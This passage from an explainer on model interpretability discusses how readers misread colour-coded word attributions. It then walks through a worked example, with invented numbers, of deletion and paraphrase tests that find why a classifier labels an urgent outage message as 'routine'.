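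A word's own colour had by far the strongest effect on its importance rating, but the colours of its neighbours mattered too. With random scores, a high score on "New" could make "York" seem more important, because readers see the two words as a phrase. A high score on an unrelated neighbour made a word seem less important by contrast. With SHAP values instead of random scores, the word to the right had more influence within a phrase. Readers also rated long words differently from short ones with the same score.

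With random scores, the influence within phrases appeared mainly when the rated word had a moderate score. This could make diffuse attributions especially easy to misread, because they often give many words a moderate colour. Jacovi and colleagues didn't test this, and they caution that their results apply to the kind of display and readers they studied. Sorting phrases into a list and testing each one's effect would avoid the problem, because readers wouldn't have to judge importance by colour.

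### Testing a suspected cause in a short prompt

A developer can combine a ranking with direct tests. Suppose a model has to label messages as "urgent" or "routine", and it labels this one "routine":

"Hi team, no rush, but the server is down and customers cannot log in. Reply whenever suits you."

The numbers in this example are invented. The developer first chooses the output to explain, which is the logit for "routine" minus the logit for "urgent". This difference is 1.2, so "routine" is 77% likely if these are the only two options.

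Next, the developer takes candidates from a ranking for this difference. Redundant cues can have weak gradients, so also adding phrases that rank high under integrated gradients is safer. Suppose the candidates are "Hi team", "no rush, but" and "Reply whenever suits you". The developer deletes each phrase alone, then each pair.

| Deleted text | Logit difference | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2 | routine |
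| "Hi team" | 1.1 | routine |
| "no rush, but" | 1.0 | routine |
| "Reply whenever suits you" | 0.9 | routine |
| "Hi team" and "no rush, but" | 0.9 | routine |
| "Hi team" and "Reply whenever suits you" | 0.8 | routine |
| "no rush, but" and "Reply whenever suits you" | −1.4 | urgent |

None of the single deletions changes the label. Deleting the last two phrases separately lowers the difference by 0.2 and 0.3, but deleting them together lowers it by 2.6. The combined effect is much larger than the sum of 0.5, which suggests that the phrases are redundant. If it had been smaller than the sum, the phrases would probably have depended on each other.

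The effect could still come from shortening the message, so the developer replaces the two phrases with neutral text of similar length, such as "as noted before," and "Sent from my phone". If the difference stays near −1.4, length isn't the explanation.

The developer then compares the result with random edits, each of which deletes one stretch of three words and one of four to match the lengths of the two phrases. Suppose none of 59 such edits lowers the difference by more than 0.6. If the candidate phrases were no different from random text, each pair would have a 1 in 60 chance of lowering the difference more than all 59 random edits. The developer tried three pairs, so the chance that at least one of them would do so would be at most 5%.

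So far, the test has identified a cause in one message. The developer now writes ten paraphrases that describe the same problem but express the lack of hurry differently, with phrases such as "take your time" and "answer when you can", and runs each version with and without those phrases. If removing them changes the label to "urgent" in eight of the ten, the cause is probably the relaxed tone. If this happens only in the original message, the particular words or their positions may matter more.

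The whole procedure takes fewer than 100 runs on a short message, plus the gradients for the rankings. It suggests a specific change to the prompt, such as an instruction to judge urgency by the problem, not the tone. The developer should test this instruction on new messages, including routine requests with the same polite phrases, because it might cause the model to label those requests as urgent.
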